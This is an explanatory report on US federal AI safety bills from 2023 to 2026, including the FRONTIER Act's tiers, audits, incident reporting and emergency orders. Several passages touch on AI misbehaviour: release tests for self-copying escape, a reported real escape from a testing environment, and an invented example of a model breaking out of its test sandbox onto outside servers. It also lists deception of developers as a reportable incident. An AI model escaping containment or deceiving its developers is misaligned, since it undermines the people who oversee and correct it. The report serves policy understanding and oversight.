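- safety standards, including tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet;
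- audits by independent experts.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs and an agency that could recall products. Unlike both men, Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed creating an agency. She thought existing regulators should set rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses. Sen. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, told her he couldn't understand how she could oppose an agency for such a transformative technology.

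Sen. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". A license might also have helped OpenAI commercially, since a large company can afford compliance costs that would put a small competitor out of business. This possible benefit is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

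Sen. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover everything AI could do, from fake songs to fake photographs of politicians. Altman replied that he wanted the license for much more powerful systems that might come later, not for what models could do in 2023.

The senators spent much of the hearing on more immediate problems such as elections, copyright, local news and jobs. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear. When pressed, Altman said the industry could do "significant harm to the world", but did not say how.

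### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, turned the licensing idea into a one-page framework that September. Under their plan, companies would need a license from an independent oversight body to develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Applicants would have to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them.

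The framework would also let people harmed by AI sue the developer, and it would deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Hawley and Blumenthal already had a separate bill on Section 230. When Hawley asked the Senate to pass that bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it.

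The licensing plan never became a bill in the 118th Congress. It was one page long, too short to specify which models were advanced enough to need a license or how much risk would justify refusing one. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill on testing advanced AI.

### Schumer's forums and the roadmap

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, tried to build agreement before anyone wrote a major bill. He worked with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. In the fall of 2023 they held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. Guests at the first forum included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, along with union and civil rights leaders. One in December was partly about "doomsday scenarios".

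The forums were closed to the public and the press. Hawley skipped the first one and objected that Congress was letting the largest technology companies advise it in private. Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also thought the public should be able to hear what the executives said.

Supporters of the private forums thought people would speak more frankly without cameras. SiliconANGLE's *Bipartisan Senate group proposes $32B in annual federal funding for AI innovation* (2024) quoted the senators' other argument, that the forums were meant to complement the committees' work because AI did not fit neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. This is a good reason for senators from different committees to learn together, but not for doing so in private. Anyone can read Hirono's objection to licensing and judge Altman's answer because the May hearing was public, but no comparable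 record exists of how executives answered senators in the forums.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a 31-page roadmap, *Driving the U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its main spending proposal was "at least $32 billion per year" for AI innovation outside defense, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Working Group's AI Policy Roadmap Calls for $32B Funding Boost*. The Hill reported the proposal as "$32 billion in funding by 2026", which sounds like a total. The 2026 date comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory panel that recommended in 2021 that yearly spending rise to $32 billion by that year.

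The senators were much less specific about safety. They asked committees to work out when the government should require tests of a model before release, but did not propose any such requirement. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found few explicit calls for guardrails in the senators' roadmap.

Schumer had promised to act within months rather than years, according to ABC 17 News' *Chuck Schumer and bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to control AI*. The roadmap appeared after a year of briefings and forums, less than six months before the election. FedScoop reported that Schumer now said any law "has to be bipartisan and it's going to be done by the committees", which is where bills normally start.

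### Biden's executive order

Without waiting for Congress to act, Biden signed a long executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. The order based its requirements for frontier developers on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense.

Companies had to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected the training and the model's weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous abilities. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

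Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the computing needed to reach the main threshold, so the order was aimed mostly at the next generation of models. The government would learn of a company's plan to train such a model before the model existed, which no voluntary commitment had guaranteed.

However, the order did not let the government block a release, and Republican critics argued that Biden was stretching a law meant for defense production. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. The reporting duty also depended on whoever was president, since only an act of Congress could have made it last.

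### Thune and Klobuchar's rules for risky uses

Two weeks after Biden's order, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and four other senators introduced S.3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023). The bill sorts AI systems into tiers by what people use them for, and puts most of the duties on the organization that uses a system rather than the one that built it. This approach is much closer to Montgomery's than to Altman's.

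A "high-impact" system makes decisions that significantly affect someone's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. A bank that used AI to decide on mortgages could be covered if the system posed a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. The bank would have to send the Commerce Department a report on the system's purpose, testing and safeguards before using it, and every year after that.

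"Critical-impact" systems are those that collect biometric data without consent, help run critical infrastructure, or are used in criminal justice, and that pose a significant risk to rights or safety. An electric utility's AI system for managing its grid might be in this tier. The utility would have to assess the system's risks at least 30 days before making it publicly available, and at least every two years afterward. The Commerce Department could not block the system because of the assessment's findings. The utility would have 90 days after finishing the assessment to submit its report, so the department might not receive it until two months after the release.

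The bill's strongest requirement was self-certification. The Commerce Department would write standards for testing critical-impact systems, and each organization would certify that its own systems met them, without a required outside check. The original text, which the U.S. Congress printed again in 2024, includes fines of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The department could ban an organization from deploying a critical-impact system only if the organization had intentionally broken the law.

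In *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, the Future of Life Institute called S.3312 the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, but also found significant shortcomings. A more basic problem for catastrophic risk was that a general chatbot that could teach a novice to make a biological weapon would fall into neither of the bill's tiers, because it wouldn't be deciding on mortgages or running a power grid.

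### Two bills for a safety institute

Two bills would have established the US AI Safety Institute, or a similar body, in law. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced S.4178 with Young in April 2024. Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9497 that September, and its sponsors included Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), the revised text of S.4178, would have the institute help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI. The institute could examine models using public information or whatever companies chose to share. A related program with the Energy Department's national laboratories would test models for dangerous abilities, including autonomous cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers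 could choose whether to submit their models for testing.

A spokesperson described the House version to FedScoop as more "stripped down". It would create a center and a group of outside advisers, but not the laboratory program. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), whose title uses the initials of the two bills.

| | S.4178 (Senate) | H.R. 9497 (House) |
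|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline for creating it | 90 days | None |
| Special hiring authority | 30 people, until 2035 | 15 people, until 2029 |
| Money authorized | No amount given | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Expiry | Testing program ends after 7 years | Whole section ends after 6 years |
| New power over companies | None | None |

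The institute thought 30 people were far too few for the job. But the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) describes the House provision as authority to hire experts outside the normal process, so the numbers were probably not a limit on total staff. The $10 million was not an increase, since the existing institute received the same amount for fiscal 2025 without the bill.

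H.R. 9497 would also have barred federal and state governments from regulating a company based on information it had given the center. This would have made companies more willing to share bad news, but it would also have kept regulators from acting on that information if a test turned up something alarming.

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed S.4178, according to Transformer, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among that bill's supporters. A public institute would give these companies expert testing and a say in voluntary standards without imposing new legal duties on them.

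### The markups of July and September 2024

Cantwell's committee took up S.4178 and S.3312 on July 31, 2024, after several delays. Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments, one of which would have replaced the whole text of S.4178, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024).

At the markup, Cruz said the bill would make permanent "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and by large technology companies, MeriTalk reported. That description is hard to reconcile with the bill, which gave the institute no new enforcement powers. His better argument was that other agencies might turn voluntary guidance from NIST, the institute's parent agency, into regulation. Biden's order had asked NIST to write guidance on AI.

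The committee rejected his amendment to rescind Biden's order by 14 votes to 12, along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). But it accepted another, which would have told federal agencies to keep certain ideas about race and sex out of their AI policies, including, according to Transformer, guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". This amendment was unrelated to severe risks and may have made the bill less attractive to some Democrats.

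The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) recorded that both bills then passed by voice vote. The VET AI Act, which would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems, passed the same way. On September 11, the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9497 and eight other AI bills, also by voice vote, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&amp;T Committee* (2024).

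### What stopped the committee bills

S.4178 and S.3312 had passed the stage at which most bills fail, but the committee did not formally report them to the Senate until December 18, 16 days before they expired. FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) shows that S.4178 went onto the Senate's calendar that day but advanced no further. Schumer, who controlled the floor schedule, was a cosponsor by then. But Cruz could have blocked unanimous consent, and a cloture vote would have taken days that Schumer wanted for confirming judges.

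S.3312 got no floor vote either, although Thune was about to become majority leader. Senators tried to revive it in 2026.

The more realistic plan was to attach AI provisions to a bill that had to pass. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) suggested in August that Schumer probably intended to do this, and the law firm DLA Piper (2024) named the annual defense bill as a possible choice. Congress passed the defense bill in December without authorizing the institute. The House and Senate proposals for the institute still differed on its name, size and duties, so negotiators would have had to write a compromise.

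The November election probably hurt S.4178 more. Republicans had won the White House and both chambers, and their platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order. They had little reason to make an institute closely associated with that order permanent when they could decide its future themselves a few weeks later.

H.R. 9497 faced less obvious opposition. It had a Republican sponsor, bipartisan support and a name without the word "safety". But the American Institute of Physics' record of the bill, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), lists no action after the committee vote. House leaders never brought it to the floor, even under suspension of the rules.

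### The Romney bill and the House report

In December 2024, a group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill was much closer to Altman's proposal than anything the committees had approved. Romney had outlined the idea in April with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, a Maine independent.

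Their outline covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for sensitive fields such as bioengineering. Developers would notify the government before training such a model and protect it against theft. They would need a license to release it, and the license would depend on adequate safeguards against helping with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The license could limit how widely they shared the model. The December bill proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee these models.

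The senators limited the review to four kinds of attack so that the office would not have to judge every use of a model, which was the problem Hirono had raised. This limit also excluded loss of control, unless it involved one of those attacks. The bill had no realistic chance of passing that year because the Congress had only weeks left, no committee had time to consider it, and Romney was retiring.

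The same month, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Obernolte and Lieu, issued a 273-page report with 89 recommendations. The task force favored gradual steps and wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields, much as IBM had suggested in 2023. It found little evidence for restricting models that anyone can download. The report covered 15 topics, including agriculture, health care and national security, but had no chapter on catastrophic risk or loss of control.

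### The end of the executive order

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, along with dozens of others. This ended the order's requirement that developers tell the federal government when they were training a very large model and share their test results. The safety institute continued under another name.

If passed, the committee bills would have protected the institute but not the reporting duty. S.4178 and H.R. 9497 relied on information that companies volunteered, and S.3312 called for reports about particular uses of AI. Of the bills described here, only Romney's would have given the government comparable oversight of the largest models.

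## What would the FRONTIER Act require?

Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), every company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the federal government about serious incidents within 72 hours. Companies with higher revenue and spending would also need a published safety framework, a yearly audit and an entry in a public register. The largest companies would have to let a licensed outside organization judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The Secretary of Commerce could order any of these companies to stop developing, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

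### From the June draft to the bill

The bill began as the first title of a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft on June 4. According to LawAI, a research institute on AI and the law, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model had helped persuade her.

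Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill on July 23, with two more members from each party. That week, a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The sponsors changed a good deal in seven weeks.

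| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Two | Three |
| Lowest tier | More than 10^26 operations and over $50 million in revenue the year before | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who needs a licensed assessment | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
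| Emergency orders | None in the frontier provisions | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Money authorized | $100 million a year for three years | None |
| Expiry | Most frontier provisions end after three years | None |

The bill's new lowest tier has no minimum revenue, so it can cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Under the draft, such a laboratory could have trained the largest model in the world without any obligations to the government or the public.

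The bill omits the draft's whistleblower protection, which would have barred employers from punishing workers who reported violations of federal AI law. Workers who won a case would have got their jobs back with twice the lost pay. The bill would set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report an incident, but a company could fire an employee for using it unless another law prevented that. The reason for the omission is unclear but may be procedural. The sponsors had split the draft by committee, and workers would have taken their complaints to the Labor Department, which is outside the Energy and Commerce Committee's jurisdiction. California has its own protections for AI employees, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, but most states do not.

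### Who would have to comply

The text before the House puts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Safety framework; yearly audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
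| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The figures include a company's affiliates, so a developer could not stay in a lower tier by spreading its revenue among subsidiaries. AI spending covers development, training, security and testing, regardless of how the company accounts for it. The 36-month window moves forward every month. A company that crosses a threshold has at least 90 days to meet most of the new duties.

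A company moves up a tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. The revenue test for the middle tier is easy to pass, since $50 million over 36 months is less than $17 million a year. But a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and earned almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. If it also released no models, it would owe no transparency reports, because only a release triggers those, and its one regular duty would be to report incidents. The sponsors only partly closed this gap in the draft, and what remains matters because a laboratory's most capable model may be one it has not released.

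### Reports, frameworks and audits

A frontier developer must publish its transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report describes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, the catastrophic risk assessments the company made under its framework, their results, and how far outsiders took part. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card. If that model was above the computing threshold, the delay would have broken this rule. Google might have replied that the release was "experimental", since the bill exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but that would be hard to argue about a product open to the general public.

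The rule is weak in the lowest tier, where companies don't need a framework. A company without one could publish a report that lists no risk assessments and still comply.

Developers may black out trade secrets, security details and anything else in the report that would endanger the public. They must explain what kind of material they removed and send the full version to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They may not knowingly mislead readers.

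Large developers would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers decisions to use a model inside the company as well as decisions to release it. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements, including requirements for how companies identify their risk thresholds. The text does not clearly let the Under Secretary choose the thresholds, but it comes closer to a common standard than anything governments agreed after the Seoul summit. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the Under Secretary, each company would also have to submit a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.

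An outside auditor checks once a year whether the company has followed its framework. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

A large developer must register each year by filing a statement that names its owners and contacts and paying a fee. The Future of Privacy Forum had pointed out that the June draft lacked the ownership filings in the New York and Illinois texts, and the bill now has a version of them. A company may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement, but the Under Secretary cannot refuse a proper filing, so the rule is not the kind of licensing that Sam Altman proposed to senators in 2023. The fine for operating without a current statement is $10,000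 a day. Most other violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, and each day a violation continues counts as a new violation.

### Licensed verification

A yearly audit can only show whether a company followed its own framework, so a clean audit doesn't mean much if the framework is weak. For very large developers, the bill therefore adds a second outside reviewer, an independent verification organization, which would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The Seoul commitments left this gap open by letting each company judge its own model.

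The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors rather than developers. To get a license, an organization would have to submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its tests, its staff and how it will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Future of Privacy Forum describes independent verification as a middle ground between companies assessing themselves and the government assessing them directly. Illinois lawmakers chose outside audits without a licensing system, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

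The developer chooses and pays its verification organization, and must give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the organization sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't soften the findings before the government sees them. The developer then has 14 days to write a plan for addressing any recommended corrections, and the organization has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the main findings and this opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

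The bill requires the developer to respond to the corrections, but does not plainly require it to carry them out. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so that duty might come later. At first, a company that responded but did little would mainly face bad publicity, unless the danger was great enough for an emergency order.

The organization tests whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 20,000 people, and that researchers expect it to save 100 lives a year by speeding up drug discovery. The expected loss is 20 lives a year, so the model passes, even if a cheap safeguard could cut the risk in half, because the definition requires only that benefits outweigh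 risk. A developer that expects large benefits from its technology could justify large risks this way, so much would depend on how skeptical the verification organizations were about promised benefits.

The licensed organizations would have some reason to be strict, because the Under Secretary must revoke an organization's license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But an organization that is too strict might lose its customer. The bill also protects licensed organizations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Someone who was hurt would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organizations would take the work without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but the protection also removes a pressure that keeps other inspectors careful.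 Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the organizations are independent.

### What counts as an incident

Frontier developers in all three tiers must report "critical safety incidents". The four kinds are nearly the same as in California and New York: unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model's dangerous deception of its developer. But the bill counts a theft of weights or a loss of control even if no one is hurt, while those states count them only if they lead to death or injury. The June draft listed "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" instead of harm and deception. Read literally, that might have covered every time a user tricked a chatbot into answering a forbidden question, and important reports would have been hard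 to find among the rest.

The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. State attorneys general can sign up to receive incident reports and can sue over violations, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation takes priority.

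### Emergency orders

The June draft relied on publicity and fines. The bill adds a power to stop a model, which belongs to the Secretary of Commerce and covers developers in every tier. It works in this order:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a company's development, release or internal use of a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company normally gets notice, a chance to respond and a chance to fix the problem first. If there is no time, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing.
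2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days. It may stop all work on the model or only certain uses, customers or ways of getting access.
3. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The order lapses seven days after that decision if this comes before day 45.
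4. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. This requires a written finding with the facts and reasons, and the order lasts 90 days.
5. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the facts at that moment. The bill does not limit the number of renewals.

The Secretary must lift an order, wholly or in part, once its stated conditions are met or the imminent risk has passed. Congress gets a copy of each order within three days.

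A company cannot challenge a provisional order in court until there is a final one, except by arguing that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore shut down a company's main product for up to 45 days without a judge reviewing the evidence. During that time, the Secretary or someone who works for the Secretary runs the hearing. Once there is a final order, the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and must hear the case quickly. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise. These terms are hard on a company, but they suit an emergency, in which a long lawsuit could outlast the danger.

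The trigger is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Read literally, any model that carries such a chance today poses a "present" risk, even if the harm is years away. Companies would surely argue that "imminent" must narrow the trigger somehow, and a judge might well agree.

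An order would normally extend to modified copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the company, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It probably wouldn't bind a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order, so for openly released models this power would often come too late. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who willfully breaks one, or directs others to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

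The same part of the bill limits the rest of the government. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A company could sue to block any other restriction imposed for that reason. In its commentary on the June draft, LawAI argued that it was a serious problem for officials to act against AI companies using legally doubtful powers that were designed for other purposes and gave companies no due process. The bill addresses this problem only for actions based on imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could probably still impose export controls by citing ordinary national security reasons.

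### Three companies and one escape

Three invented companies illustrate the bill's tiers some years after it has become law. Tansy, a research laboratory, has spent $3 billion on AI over 36 months and earned $20 million, so it is in the lowest tier. Corvid earned $900 million and spent $4 billion, which makes it a large developer. Halyard is very large, with $30 billion in revenue and $60 billion in spending.

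At each company, a model under test finds a flaw in its test environment, gets onto the internet and runs code on a university's servers. Engineers confirm this at 9 a.m. on March 1 and shut the model down by noon. All three companies must report the incident by 9 a.m. on March 4, because the model acted outside its developer's control for a while. Since the bill doesn't define loss of control, their lawyers might have some basis for arguing that a developer hasn't lost control of a model it can switch off in three hours, but a company that kept silent on that basis would risk fines of up to $1 million a day. If the servers had run hospital equipment and lives were at risk, the company would have had to call law enforcement by 9 a.m. on March 2.

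If Tansy reports on the morning of March 14, ten days late, it could be fined up to $10 million, half of everything it earned in three years. Halyard would face the same maximum fine for the same delay, but that is only 0.1% of its average yearly revenue. The daily fines would hurt a company like Tansy far more than one like Halyard, whose models are probably more dangerous.

Corvid reports on time, but it had promised in its framework to test every new model on machines with no internet connection, and its engineers skipped that step. Skipping it is a separate violation because the company has to comply with its own framework. The next yearly audit should describe the violation, and the public would be able to read at least a summary.

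Halyard's verification organization studies the logs and decides on March 8 that its last favorable report no longer holds. The organization must send a supplemental report within seven days. If Halyard receives the report on March 15, it has until March 22 to tell the organization what it will do and until April 5 to send its response to the Under Secretary, along with the organization's opinion.

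The organization also concluded on March 8 that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, because it could have done the same to a power grid. It must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by March 11. The Secretary serves a provisional order on March 12 that bans all use of the model. Halyard asks for a hearing on March 22, the last day it can, and the Secretary has until April 21 to decide. The provisional order expires on April 26. The Secretary upholds it and issues a final order on April 24, which lasts until July 23 unless renewed. Halyard can ask a court to look at the evidence only after the final order. If its engineers had kept using the model for five days despite the ban, the company would owe up to $50 million.

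The Secretary could issue the same order against Tansy or Corvid, but nobody has a duty to refer their cases. Their reports go to the Under Secretary, who must review them but need not do anything more.

### Objections to the bill

The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but predicted that neither safety advocates nor big technology companies would be entirely happy with it. Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville professor, told the newspaper the bill was a "positive step" because it is based on the premise that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight. Most of the complaints below are about what the bill leaves out.

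**The thresholds can only go up.** Every two years the Under Secretary must review the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, taking account of advances in efficiency, and may raise them but not lower them. This is odd, because greater efficiency lets developers build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold. The developer of a model trained just below that threshold would not have to file reports on it, and no emergency order could apply to it. The one-way rule does assure small companies that no regulator will extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. Congress could also lower the threshold itself, but that is a weak safeguard because it has rarely passed anything on frontier AI. The sponsors could fix the problem by changing a few words.

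**The Act would not give anyone the power to investigate.** The Under Secretary would have no authority to subpoena documents or question engineers. An incident report would only have to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything later regulations add. For very large developers, the Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident and ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it. The Attorney General could get documents through a lawsuit. For developers in the two lower tiers, the government would mostly rely on what the company chose to report.

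**The bill authorizes no funding, and its only fees cover the cost of the register.** The June draft would have authorized $300 million over three years for the Commerce Department's AI center, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have let the center charge fees. Congress decides actual spending in separate bills and can fund an office without an authorization. But the Under Secretary would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, including one for licensing verification organizations. Very large developers would not need an assessment until a year after the first organization with room for a client got its license, so the requirement would never take effect if the office had no staff to issue licenses.

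**The official in charge would not need Senate confirmation.** The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for no fixed term, and nothing in the bill would stop the Secretary from dismissing an official over unwelcome findings. Recent turnover gives reason to worry, since the center lost two directors between April and July 2026, one after four days. Supporters can answer that skipping a Senate vote is faster, which matters when the first rules are due in six months. The most drastic power also belongs to the Secretary, whom the Senate does confirm. But the Under Secretary would decide who may inspect the largest AI companies, and senators would normally want to question someone with that job.

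Complying with the FRONTIER Act seems unlikely to strain a company that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years. A very large developer would have to pay for a yearly audit and for assessments every six months, respond to each one within two weeks, and show outsiders its most valuable secrets. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls the bill a "risk-based framework", and its heavier duties fall on the companies best able to pay. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. Companies have more reason to fear a 45-day shutdown based on a mistake than the expense of complying.

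### Trahan's redraft

By November 2026 Trahan was rewriting the bill, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would widen incident reporting. It would also require companies to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to develop more capable ones with few people involved, and to have outsiders audit it.

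The July text covers automated AI research only indirectly. A large developer has to summarize the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, so it would have to mention automated AI research if it considered that work a catastrophic risk. If it didn't, the government might not hear about the work until something went wrong. With a specific disclosure rule, officials could learn how much of the research a company had handed over to its models, whatever the company thought of the risk. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

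## How do the other AI safety bills of 2025 and 2026 differ?

The FRONTIER Act combines several methods, while most of the other bills rely on one. Bills from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal and from Sen. Mark Warner would require developers to give the government access to a model before release, but officials could not reject the model. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require companies to keep a working off switch. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. Narrower bills cover lawsuits over hacking, standards for AI agents and whistleblower protections.

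| Bill | Sponsors | Trigger | Main duty | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | More than 10^26 operations | Take part in government testing | Energy Department | No release; at least $1 million a day |
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner (D) | High performance on dangerous tasks | Give access 21 days before release | National Security Agency; a board at NIST | At least $100,000 a day |
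| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Over $100 million in computing and at least $500 million in yearly revenue | Be able to shut the model down; report incidents | Homeland Security Department | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Superintelligence; for the pause, 10^25 operations | Do not build it; pause other advanced work | New Department of AI | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution |
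| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Khanna (D) | Models capable of recursive self-improvement | Wait for federal safeguards | Federal government | Criminal penalties |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Hacking by an AI agent | Answer to victims in court | Courts | Civil liability |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan (D) | Hacking by an AI agent | Answer to victims in court | Courts | Civil liability |
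| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Use of AI agents by organizations | NIST writes standards | NIST | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley (R), with cosponsors from both parties | A worker reports a danger or violation | Do not retaliate | Labor Department, then courts | Job back, with double the lost pay |

### Testing before release

In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to require licenses for advanced models. Their bill of September 2025, S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), is milder. It covers anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, starting when they take steps toward the training run. These developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, if the department asked, give it the model's code, training data and weights.

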